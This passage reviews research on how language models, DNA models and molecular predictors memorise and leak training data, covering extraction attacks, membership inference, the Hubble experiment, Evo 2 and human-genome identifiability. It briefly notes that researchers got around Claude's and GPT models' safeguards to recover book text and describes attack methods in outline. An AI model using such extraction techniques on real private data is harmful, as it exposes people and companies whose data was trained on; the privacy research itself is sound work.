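In 2021 Nicholas Carlini's team had the language model GPT-2 generate large amounts of text and picked out passages copied from its training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) traces the work that followed. By 2023 Carlini's team had found that larger models memorise more, and that a model is more likely to complete a passage if it saw the passage often or if the tester supplies a longer opening. Milad Nasr's team then extracted gigabytes of training text from various models and found a way past ChatGPT's safeguards. Nasr's team found that many open models had memorised between 0.16% and 1.44% of their pretraining data, according to *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, in which the research group SAFR AI describes its own attacks.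 *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes other estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10%.

Later commercial models have more safeguards, but these do not always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover books from four of these models in August and September 2025. Single runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The team had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models first, but not those of the other two. They tried eleven copyrighted books in all, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a famous novel is much easier to recover than a document that appears online once.

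Newer models still memorise some of their training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing AI, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost exactly.

These experiments measure what a determined tester can get out of a model, which may be much more than an ordinary user would see. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the two in three open models, the largest of them OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights. The researchers searched each model's entire training corpus for copies of what it generated. They counted an output as a long match if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the corpus.

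When models were given the opening of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% of their outputs contained a long match with the training data. With everyday sentences as prompts, 0.4% to 0.9% did. With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, and was highest for OLMo 3, which mostly produced code and programming exercises. Much of the copied text was boilerplate such as software licences, which appears many times in the training data and is rarely sensitive. But in 6.6% of unprompted outputs from Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, the long match began with a passage that occurred only once in the training data. An owner therefore can't assume that a model will repeat only common text, or that it will repeat training text only under attack.

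### When a match counts as memorisation

A model can also reproduce a training passage by chance, especially a short one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose comparing training passages with similar passages that the model was not trained on. If the model completes both equally often, the matches are not evidence of memorisation.

They tried this with OLMo 2, another model with 32 billion weights, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens and about 1.84% of the later ones, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. At 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later ones, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

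Cooper and colleagues also distinguish between memorising a passage and being able to extract it. They compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, with later books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any original passage in the later book. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by this measure, but the probabilities were often so small that an attacker could expect to obtain only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe.

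Such a passage is safe from someone who has to wait for the model to generate it, but someone who has already guessed the text and can see the model's probabilities may be able to confirm the guess if the text's probability is unusually high.

### The Hubble experiment

It is hard to tell whether an existing model memorised a passage because the passage was easy to predict or because the model saw it many times. To separate these causes, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models in pairs. One model in each pair learned from ordinary English web text, and the other from the same text with extra passages planted in it.

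The main experiment used eight models with either 1 billion or 8 billion weights, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, one model trained with planted text and one without it. The planted text included extracts from books, court cases, invented biographies, chat logs and exam questions. The team randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times, using the items that appeared zero times as a comparison group. To keep the counts accurate, the team first removed matching documents from the web text. The planted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

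The main finding was that memorisation depends on how often a record appears relative to the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every test than those trained on 100 billion. Sixteen copies of a biography make up only a fifth as much of the larger corpus as of the smaller one, and the model reads more unrelated text between copies. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it alongside removing duplicates. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an item.

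When the attacker already knew most of a biography, attacks on the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus almost always found the missing detail if the model had trained on 16 copies of that biography. They succeeded much less often when the attacker knew only the person's name. Success also depended on the type of detail, so the model might retain only some of the facts in a biography.

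Removing exact duplicates may not be enough to prevent this. Wei and colleagues trained more models on reworded versions of the same biographies, and attackers could still recover personal details. With many versions, an attacker who knew only a name did better against the larger of these models than against the one trained on identical copies. A scientific dataset that describes the same patient or experiment in several different documents might carry a similar risk.

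The choice of test also affected the result. The model's prediction error was measurably lower on Wikipedia passages planted four times than on unseen passages, but the model did not start reproducing passages until they had been planted about 16 times. A developer who checked only for copied text would have missed the effect at four copies.

In a second experiment, the team trained six 1-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens and confined the planted text to one half or one quarter of training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if the copies had been spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training, so that the model can forget it as training continues.

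Other work suggests this advice has limits. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, an open model of about the same size, did much of its memorising early in training. The two results are compatible if the passages Pythia memorised kept reappearing, which would have stopped it from forgetting them. Forgetting can also be slow. Barmina and colleagues tested a version of Comma that had trained on another 30 billion tokens, one third of them from its original corpus. When given the same openings, it produced long matches to that corpus in 11.4% of outputs, down from 13.6% before the extra training.

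Deleting a memorised record after training is harder still. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of "unlearning", which adjust a finished model to remove particular information. All three also damaged information about similar records that the model was supposed to keep.

Hubble gives the clearest evidence that repetition and dilution change how much a model memorises, because the team assigned the copies at random. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that its tests set only a lower limit on what the models retained. The largest model had 8 billion weights, and none of the planted items was a genome, molecule or measurement.

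### Why membership inference often comes close to chance

Researchers usually evaluate membership inference attacks by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that an attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

Wei and colleagues ran four simple attacks on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the best of the four attacks' scores for each of three kinds of planted text.

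| Copies in training | Little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The attacks did little better than guessing on text that appeared only once, as distinctive documents in a large corpus usually do. Developers often train on such a corpus for a single pass, so each document changes the model's weights slightly, and then billions of other tokens change them again. Membership is also hard to define for text. If a news story is missing from the training data but a lightly edited copy is there, the model has trained on nearly the same text, yet an attack that flags the story as training data will be counted as wrong.

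Some earlier studies reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8, because their members and non-members differed in ways other than membership. A benchmark called WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. An article about an election held after the cutoff can't have been in the training data, and anyone can tell this without using the model. Al Sahili and colleagues recount that Matthieu Meeus's team separated members from non-members almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks of this kind with a simple program that looked only at which words appeared. When Michael Duan's team drew both groups from the same dataset, existing attacks often did little better than guessing.

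Critics of Duan's approach say it makes the task unusually hard by removing differences a real attacker could use. They may be right, but a correct guess based on an article's date shows nothing about what the model leaked. A hospital could easily make the same mistake if it tested its model on patients admitted after training ended. An attack might then succeed only because the hospital had since changed its laboratory tests or diagnostic codes. Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia comparison may have a milder form of this problem, since its unseen articles were newer and possibly harder to predict.

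The attacks may still have done badly because they were weak. The strongest attacks need many reference models for comparison, and training these takes too much computation when the target is a large language model. To run such attacks on smaller models, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each. They divided a web corpus at random, so that dates and topics could not reveal which texts were in the training data, and used 128 reference models for each main attack.

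The attacks clearly beat guessing, but not by much. AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size. The result for a given record was also unstable, and could change when the model was trained again with the data in a different order.

An attacker who has a model's weights and a small sample of its known training data may do better. SAFR AI used both to build an attack on pretrained models. At low false-positive rates, the attack identified hundreds of times as many training examples as simpler attacks did. Few outsiders would have a sample of controlled data, but a dishonest collaborator might, and a developer testing the model before release would.

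### Whether membership inference helps with extraction

An attacker who generates a large amount of text needs to tell copied passages from invented ones, and membership inference seems suited to this. Al Sahili and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights. They used 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the training data and that the benchmark's designers had chosen to be fairly easy to extract. For each passage, they generated 20 possible continuations and used various membership attacks to pick the one most likely to be a copy.

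Choosing the continuation to which the model gave the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best membership attack. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%.

Membership attacks helped somewhat more with deciding whether to trust the chosen continuation. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best attack recognised 40.9% of the correct continuations, compared with 37.2% for the model's probability alone. The probability is therefore already useful to an attacker, and the more complicated methods add little.

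Hayes and colleagues tested whether the records most exposed to membership inference are also easy to extract. They took the 1,000 records that their attack most confidently classified as members of one model's training data, 713 of them correctly. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The result confirms in practice that a failed extraction does not rule out membership inference.

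Those 713 correct answers also depended on half of the tested records being members. If only one candidate in 1,000 had been a member, an attack that distinguished members from non-members equally well would have been right about 0.25% of the time when it labelled a record as a member.

### A dispute over scoring

The position paper *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) argues that accuracy and AUC give a misleading picture of privacy risk. Both measures can hide an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty. Baidoo and Diboo recommend that researchers report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% or less, compare attacks with simple guessing, draw members and non-members from the same period, and report results for pretraining and fine-tuning separately.

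Hayes and colleagues' results support the complaint about AUC. When they trained a small model for two passes over its data, the AUC rose from 0.628 after the first pass to 0.744 after the second, but the attack did slightly worse at very low false-positive rates. A reader who saw only the AUC would conclude that membership risk had grown at those rates too.

The rest of the critique is less convincing. Baidoo and Diboo ran no new attacks and based their main comparison on four earlier studies. They list Hayes and colleagues' data as "post-hoc", meaning that the two groups were assembled after training, but Hayes and colleagues had split their corpus at random beforehand. Their proposed benchmark combines several signals into one score and averages it over all the records, which could hide a small number of badly exposed people, just as AUC does.

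### What raises or lowers leakage

**Repetition** has the most consistent effect. When Barmina and colleagues gave the language model Comma the opening of a training document, it produced the correct next 50 tokens 0.9% of the time if the passage had appeared once and 48.5% of the time if it had appeared ten times or more, though the second figure comes from only 26 prompts. Even a few repetitions make a difference. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails containing phone numbers, then gave them the text before each number. Llama-3.2-1B correctly completed 33.5% of the numbers it had been trained on once and 73.6% of those it had been trained on five times. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the figures were 44.8% and 94.4%. The emails came from a public collection, so some may also have been in the models' pretraining data.

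Increasing **corpus size** usually reduces leakage, as Hubble found, but not always. Hayes and colleagues trained models of one size on between 50,000 and 10 million documents, with a single pass over each dataset. Membership inference worked best at around 1 million documents, with an AUC of 0.753. The AUC fell below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger datasets. Adding public data to a small private dataset might therefore not reduce every kind of leakage at first.

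Extraction increases with **model size**. In Al Sahili and colleagues' test, the share of passages recovered rose from 19.8% for a model with 125 million weights to 70.6% for one with 6 billion. Membership inference also became easier as Hayes and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the dataset the same. When they enlarged both, as developers normally do, the pattern disappeared, and their largest model was among the hardest to attack. Compressing a finished model by storing its weights less precisely reduces copying, but *Bits and Memories* (2026) warns developers not to rely on this to remove memorised text.

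**More passes over the data** repeat every record. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 140 million weights for ten passes, and the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. In another test, they kept the total amount of training the same but used half as many documents twice each, which raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

**Fine-tuning** can expose much more than pretraining does. SAFR AI fine-tuned several models on 1,000 passages each, and after a single pass its attack identified about 95% of the passages as training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack compared the fine-tuned model with the original, which an outsider can easily do when the original is public. Extracting the text took slightly more training. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, SAFR AI recovered the next 50 for about one seventh of the passages after two passes through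 Llama-7B's fine-tuning data, half after three and nine tenths after four.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it memorised during pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that after three large models were fine-tuned on some authors' work, they reproduced long stretches of other authors' books, which they had not done before. They hardly did so after fine-tuning on machine-written stories.

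This matters for scientific models because laboratories often add controlled data by fine-tuning a public model. The fine-tuning dataset is small, the model may train on it several times, and it comes at the end of training, the stage from which Hubble's models retained the most.

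## Leakage from models of DNA

NIH paused the sharing of genomic models largely because of evidence from language models. Researchers have since tested DNA models directly and found that they can also memorise training sequences, but the main tests used DNA from viruses, bacteria and yeast, or random strings of bases. Human genomes are so alike that the same tests could flag shared DNA as a leak, or miss a real one.

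### Recovering training sequences from Evo 2

In the most direct test, from October 2026, Mao, Wang and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 (*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*). They chose Evo 2 partly because its training data is public, so they could check the model's outputs against it. They acted as an outside user who can see those outputs but not the model's probabilities.

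The team gave Evo 2 short openings from the DNA of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and from plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome), and had the model continue each opening many times. Close agreement among the continuations might mean that the model was reproducing a memorised sequence, since they should have differed if it was generating new sequences. The team therefore picked out groups of nearly identical continuations and only then compared them with training sequences it had set aside.

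The attack's 304 runs were designed to generate about 2.7 million continuations, and they produced 888 candidate groups. In 85 of the groups (9.6%), a continuation matched a training segment of at least 500 bases, with at least 99% of the bases identical. In 45, the match was at least 1,000 bases long. The longest match was 5,000 bases, the full length of the output.

Some of these matches were repetitive DNA or sequences that appear in many records. Mao and colleagues filtered out repetitive outputs and kept only those that matched a single record in the data they searched. This left 22 matches, 15 of them at least 1,000 bases long. Several runs recovered the same DNA, so the 22 matches covered only 14 distinct regions.

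A real attacker could not have checked the 888 groups against the training data and would have had to guess which tenth matched. Keeping only the largest groups raised the match rate to 16%, but left just 14 matches. Some of the groups without a match may also have been copies, because the team searched only part of the training data.

The attack worked less well on messenger RNA, the working copies of genes, from organisms with more complex cells than bacteria. Four of 115 groups matched at least 500 bases, and only one match, of 531 bases, passed all the filters.

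A high probability is a useful sign that a language model is copying its training data, but it did not help to find copied DNA in tests of Evo 2. Mao and colleagues selected the continuation with the highest probability from each of 27 runs. None of the 27 contained a 500-base match to the training data, and 26 were too repetitive to pass the filters. DNA contains many simple repeats, which a model can predict without having memorised any particular record. A tester who checked only these continuations would have found no leakage, although other outputs from the same runs did match the training data.

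### Homology

Homology is similarity between biological sequences that comes from shared ancestry. Two phages with a recent common ancestor may share thousands of nearly identical bases. A model trained on one of them and 50 of its relatives may generate that phage's sequence without having retained anything specific to that phage's training record.

Biologists may count a DNA model's recall of its training data as a success, while a privacy tester might call the same output a leak. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (2025) describes an "autocomplete" test in which researchers gave Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, parts of genes that have changed little during evolution to complete. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* (2025) objects that many tests of Evo 2's ability to generate DNA may only measure recall of sequences similar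 to its training data.

Mao and colleagues tried to rule out homology as an explanation for their 22 events. They had taken the openings from one half of the phage and plasmid records and checked for matches in the other. They then searched the half that supplied the openings for relatives of each recovered sequence. When they discarded every event with a relative at least 99% identical, 11 of the 22 remained. When they lowered the threshold to 98%, four remained.

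Those four events come from only two stretches of DNA. Three are overlapping matches of about 3,500 bases each in the same phage genome, and the fourth is a 517-base match in a plasmid. The team also screened a larger set of 84 groups, which included smaller groups of continuations. Of these, 26 survived at a threshold of 99% and 15 at 98%. The same 15 survived at 95%, because the search had found no relatives for them.

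The surviving matches are good evidence that Evo 2 can reproduce long training sequences that have no close relatives in the half that the team searched. Close relatives may still exist elsewhere in the training data, which contains more than 8.8 trillion bases. The team compared phages only with other phages, and plasmids only with other plasmids. Phages often insert their DNA into bacterial genomes, which are also in the training data but were not screened.

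The study also reports no comparison with phages absent from Evo 2's training data. Without a baseline like the one Cooper and colleagues used for language models, nobody can say how many of the 85 matches would have occurred even if Evo 2 had not been trained on the matching phages.

Some of the 18 events that the screen discarded may also have been real memorisation, because models memorise repeated text most readily and a sequence with many near-identical relatives is in effect repeated. Homology also matters less when the whole family of sequences is secret. If a company trained a model on its own engineered bacteria, a competitor who recovered the DNA they all share would learn something valuable even without knowing which strain it came from.

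### Canaries in four DNA models

Nemecek and colleagues avoided the problem of homology by planting canaries made of random bases, which have no evolutionary relatives. They fine-tuned SimpleDNALM, a small model they built for the study, and the existing models HyenaDNA, DNABERT-2 and Evo. They trained each model separately on four datasets of 1,000 sequences, each 256 bases long. One dataset was random, and the others came from the bacterium *E. coli*, from yeast, and from several species' promoters, the regions where cells begin to read genes.

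The researchers added 100 canaries of 64 bases to each dataset. They inserted 25 once, 25 five times, 25 ten times and 25 twenty times. They then ran three tests. The first was an extraction test, in which they gave the model the start of a canary and searched for the rest among its most probable continuations. The second compared the model's perplexity on canaries with its perplexity on unseen sequences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sequence, and guessing uniformly among the four bases gives a perplexity of 4. The third was a membership inference attack on the ordinary training sequences.

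The table gives the range of each model's average results across the four datasets. A perplexity ratio above 1 means the model predicted canaries better than unseen sequences.

| Model | Weights | Canaries extracted | Perplexity ratio (unseen ÷ canary) | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | 45–51% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.72–0.76 |
| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | 15–23% | 0.53–0.96 | 0.73–0.74 |
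| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 9–17% | 1.51–1.61 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Evo | 7 billion | 67–100% | 1.29–1.53 | 0.70–0.79 |

Repetition had the clearest effect on SimpleDNALM. The team extracted 8% to 12% of the canaries it had planted once and 88% to 100% of those it had planted 20 times. Extraction rose more slowly for HyenaDNA, to between 18% and 40% at 20 copies, and hardly changed for DNABERT-2. From Evo, the team extracted every canary in the three datasets of real DNA, including those it had planted once.

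The team fine-tuned Evo with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Evo still memorised training data, even though training so few weights might be expected to leave little room for individual records. The study can't show whether LoRA increased or reduced leakage, because the team did not also fine-tune all of Evo's weights. Evo was the only model trained with LoRA, but it was also about 60 times larger than the next largest, so its size may explain the result.

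Nemecek and colleagues extracted an average of 67% of Evo's canaries on random DNA, with results of 5%, 96% and 100% in three runs. In the 5% run, Evo predicted the canaries no better than unseen sequences, so it had apparently learned almost nothing from fine-tuning. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that extraction is easier when the surrounding data has biological structure, but the other two runs give little reason to think that random data protects against extraction.

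The three tests often disagreed. DNABERT-2 seemed fairly safe in the extraction test, but its perplexity was much lower on canaries than on unseen sequences. SimpleDNALM showed almost no difference in perplexity, but the extraction test recovered about half of its canaries. A developer who ran only one test could easily have approved either model.

Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. HyenaDNA's average perplexity on unseen sequences ranged from 15 to 36 across datasets. This is much worse than blind guessing, so its low extraction rate is weak evidence of how a well-trained version would behave. DNABERT-2 had a perplexity of 2.69 on unseen random DNA. No model can predict random bases, so this figure must partly measure something else and isn't comparable with the other models' scores.

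The membership attacks reached AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79, higher than most such attacks on pretrained language models. However, Nemecek and colleagues report only AUCs for this test, not the true-positive rates at low false-positive rates that they recommend, so their results don't show how many sequences an attacker could confidently identify.

The experiment also made memorisation unusually easy. The team added 900 copies of canaries to 1,000 ordinary sequences, so canaries made up nearly half of the training items and about 18% of the bases. In the Hubble experiment on language models, planted text made up less than 0.1% of the training data. Evo trained for up to 25 passes, so it may have processed a canary "planted once" as many as 25 times. These conditions most resemble those of a laboratory that fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a very small dataset, so the results are much weaker evidence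 about a sequence that appears once in a huge pretraining corpus.

### What makes a human genome identifying

All humans share about 99.5% of their DNA (Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2021, *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data*). The rest consists of variants, which are places where people's DNA differs, most often by a single base. Millions of people may carry a given common variant, but very few carry the same combination of several dozen.

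Suppose that two versions of a base are equally common. Each person inherits two copies, one from each parent, so the chances of having two of the first version, one of each, or two of the second are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The probability that two unrelated people match at that position is:

(1/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 3/8

If the positions are independent, the probability that two unrelated people match at 30 such positions is (3/8)³⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. Among 8 billion unrelated people, the chance that anyone else matched a given person would be about 1 in 750. Most real variants are less informative, because one version is rarer than the other and people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2025) cites studies that estimate that 30 to 80 variants are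 needed to identify a person.

In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) reconstructed short stretches of people's DNA from the embeddings that three models produced, then tried to find each person in a group of 1,000. With Evo 2 and a version of Nucleotide Transformer, 32 stretches of 25 bases, or 800 of the genome's roughly 3 billion bases, were enough to pick the right person 99% of the time. The researchers had chosen stretches that contained common variants and knew where each belonged in the genome. When they chose stretches at random, they needed 512 of them.

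A poor reconstruction of someone's DNA can still identify them. The sequences that Kreuer and colleagues recovered from DNABERT-2's embeddings were on average only 51% to 56% similar to the originals, compared with 34% to 44% for random guesses. Even so, 256 stretches with common variants identified the right person 99% of the time. The DNA was input to the models, not training data, so the experiment doesn't measure memorisation.

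The similarity between people also means that the measures Mao and colleagues used for phages would fail on human DNA. They counted a sequence as a match if it was at least 99% identical to a training record. Most stretches of DNA from any two people would meet that threshold, so a model that reproduced the public reference genome would seem to have leaked the DNA of every patient in its training data. Their screen for relatives would instead miss real leaks, because it would discard even a perfect copy of one patient's DNA for being nearly identical to every other patient's. A useful test has to focus on the variants and measure whether the model reproduces one person's combination more often than chance and ancestry would explain.

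### Tests on human cohorts

A few researchers have run tests of this kind on public data from human volunteers. They used fairly small generative models that were trained on lists of people's variants and produced synthetic genomes in the same form. Most used data from the 1000 Genomes Project, which has published the DNA of 2,504 people from 26 populations.

Oprisanu and colleagues tested membership inference against four such generators, each trained on 1,000 variants from one chromosome. The attacker had the target's DNA and a set of synthetic genomes, but not the generator that produced them. The attacker also trained reference generators for comparison.

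Cohort size made a large difference. With training data from 117 Utah residents, three of the four versions of the most effective attack beat guessing for 94% to 99% of targets against two of the generators. When the team tested one of these generators on the 2,504 people from the 1000 Genomes Project, the same attack beat guessing for only 43% to 50% of targets, so it was ineffective overall. This resembles the dilution that Hubble found in language models.

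However, individual results varied widely around the average. How well a generator protected someone depended on who else was in the training data, and the researchers could not predict it. An attacker who knew only 5% of a target's variants could estimate the rest, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. In the Utah group, this partial knowledge was enough for an attack on one generator to beat guessing for about 90% of targets.

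These results cast doubt on the suggestion in *Generating synthetic genotypes using diffusion models* (2025) that a database could safely publish synthetic genomes if it kept the model secret. Withholding the model makes some attacks harder, but the attacker in Oprisanu and colleagues' study had no access to the model that generated the genomes.

Belfiore and colleagues tested language models on variants from chromosome 22 of the same 2,504 people. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and trained a model about a tenth that size from scratch. About 95% of the mutations GPT-2 generated were in its training data, compared with almost none of those the smaller model generated.

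These figures are hard to interpret as evidence of leakage from the larger model, for the same reason as the phage matches. Many people share the common variants, so a model that lists them reveals nothing about any one person. GPT-2 also gave nearly all its synthetic people the same mutations. The small model generated fewer known mutations partly because it produced false ones instead, some of them on the wrong chromosome. Its membership scores were lower on average than GPT-2's, and training with differential privacy generally lowered scores further, but the results of all the attacks varied considerably between rounds.

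The most recent of these studies, *PRISM-G* (Correa Rojo, Moreau and Ertaylan, 2026), tested three kinds of generator for several kinds of leakage, using up to 65,535 variants from the 1000 Genomes Project. Membership signals were generally low. One generator, a restricted Boltzmann machine, produced no synthetic genomes that were unusually close to a real person's, so it would have passed a check of overall similarity. But it reproduced uncommon variants more often than expected, and these are the variants most likely to identify a particular person or family.

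Correa Rojo and colleagues warn that a low score on their measure is not evidence that a model has memorised nothing. A high score can also mislead, because people with shared ancestry have similar DNA regardless of memorisation. *Privacy-hardened and hallucination-resistant synthetic data generation with logic-solvers* (2025) describes a test that accounts for ancestry better. The researchers split a cohort at random, generated synthetic genomes from each half, and measured whether real genomes were closer to the synthetic ones from their own half than to those from the other. Since the two halves have similar ancestry, a consistent difference would suggest that the generator had leaked information about the people it trained on.

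### From public sequences to controlled genomes

None of these studies tested the case that most concerns NIH, in which a laboratory fine-tunes a large DNA model on controlled-access human genomes. Some foundation models have been trained on human cohorts. *Nucleotide Transformer* (2025) describes models trained on 3,202 human genomes and the genomes of 850 other species. But these human genomes are public, and neither Mao and colleagues nor Nemecek and colleagues tested the models for leakage.

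Nemecek and colleagues' results for Evo are the strongest reason for concern. They show that a large DNA model can memorise almost everything new in a small fine-tuning dataset, and a study of a rare disease may have only a few hundred participants. However, every base of a random canary is new to the model, whereas only about one base in 200 differs between two people. The results therefore show that such a model has the capacity to store one person's variants, but not that it would do so if trained on human genomes.

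A leaked fragment might also be too short to identify anyone. If people differ at 0.5% of positions, a 500-base fragment contains two or three differences on average. A 3,500-base fragment, the length of the phage matches that survived Mao and colleagues' screen, contains about 17. Because people inherit neighbouring variants together, 17 neighbouring variants identify a person less well than 17 spread across the genome. An attacker would usually need several fragments and some way to tell that they came from the same person, although a very rare variant could point to one family by itself.

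Short fragments offer no protection against membership inference. Nemecek and colleagues measured it only for single sequences of 256 bases, but a participant in a genetic study contributes billions, so the AUC for one short sequence doesn't show how exposed that person would be.

Family studies may carry an additional risk, because relatives share long stretches of DNA, including rare variants, without having identical genomes. Training data from three generations of a family would contain the same rare variants several times, even after the model's developers had removed every exact duplicate. Hubble's language models similarly memorised personal details from reworded biographies.

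Nemecek and colleagues recommend further tests closer to real use, with canaries that carry known disease-causing variants and training sets that range from small cohorts to the size of a national biobank.

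## Leakage from models of molecules and medical records

Researchers have tested models of molecules and medical records under more realistic conditions than they have tested DNA models. Several medical teams used real hospital data, and staff from the drug company AstraZeneca took part in the main study of molecules. But nearly all the molecular evidence comes from small predictors, which a laboratory trains for a single task. In medicine, teams have also tested foundation models, including language models with up to 70 billion weights.

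### Identifying molecules in a predictor's training data

In *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025) attacked neural networks that predict a yes-or-no property of a molecule. They used four published datasets as stand-ins for a company's secret ones.

| Question | Molecules in training | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
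| Does it cross from the blood into the brain? | 859 | 76% |
| Does it cause mutations in the Ames test? | 3,264 | 54% |
| Did it rank among the top 5% in a screen for binding to a target protein? | 48,837 | 4.9% |
| Does it block hERG, an ion channel in the heart? | 137,853 | 4.5% |

The team trained each network on a random part of a dataset and held out an equally large part as non-members. It then ran two membership inference attacks, which used only the network's output scores and compared them with those of reference models. The team repeated this 20 times for each dataset and each way of describing the molecules. The main measure was how many training molecules an attack could identify without flagging any non-members.

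On the blood-brain dataset, the attacks typically identified 1% to 3% of the training molecules, or 9 to 26 of the 859. Guessing would have found about two. The rates were lower on larger datasets. On each of the two largest, only one of the two attacks beat guessing, and it found at most about 0.1% of the training molecules.

In a typical blood-brain network that Krüger and colleagues describe, one attack identified 23 of the 859 training molecules with no false positives, and both attacks together identified 53. When the team allowed ten false positives, the first attack alone found 100.

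"No false positives" here means none among about 859 non-members. The true rate could still be 0.1%, which is too high for searching a large catalogue, so the attack is more useful to a competitor with a short list of candidate molecules. Confirming that one was in the training data would show that the company had tested it, and perhaps that the company was working on a particular kind of drug.

### Why molecules from rare classes were most exposed

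In the detailed example, 21 of the 23 molecules could not cross into the brain, compared with only 24% of the whole dataset. The pattern was stronger in the heart dataset. Molecules that block hERG made up 4.5% of that dataset, but in one set of networks they made up 80% of the molecules that the more successful attack identified. The Ames dataset, where the two answers were almost equally common, showed no consistent difference.

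Krüger and colleagues suggest that rare classes are more exposed because the network is trained on less varied examples of them. The training method may also have contributed. To keep the rare class from having too little influence on training, the team weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. Each hERG blocker therefore counted about 21 times as much as a non-blocker, which could have had an effect similar to repeating its record. The team did not test this explanation.

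This matters commercially because the rare class often contains the results a company most wants to protect. In a drug screen, most molecules don't bind to the target, and the few that do are the valuable ones. An average leakage rate of 0.1% could understate the loss if the leaked molecules were mostly ones that bind.

Molecules with unusual structures were also easier to identify. In more than 80% of the combinations of dataset and molecular description, the identified molecules were less similar to their nearest neighbours in the training data than the other molecules were. But the risk did not rise steadily as similarity fell, so a company couldn't use structure alone to predict which molecules would leak.

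### How the description of a molecule changed the result

A network can receive a molecule in several forms. A fingerprint is a list of ones and zeros that records which chemical fragments are present. A SMILES string writes the structure as text. A graph lists the atoms and the bonds between them, and a message-passing network processes it by repeatedly sharing information between neighbouring atoms.

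Networks that represented molecules as graphs leaked least on every dataset. With no false positives allowed, the median share of training molecules identified was on average 66% lower than for the other representations. On the two largest datasets, attacks on graph networks did no better than guessing. Graph networks were also among the most accurate, so a company could use them to reduce its risk without giving up performance.

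The graphs themselves may not have made the difference, because each way of representing molecules was used with its own kind of network. Krüger and colleagues think it unlikely that the attacks were worse at detecting leakage from graph networks, since both attacks rely only on a network's outputs and work even when the reference models have a different design. They tested only yes-or-no predictions, so their results don't cover models that predict a quantity, such as how strongly a molecule binds.

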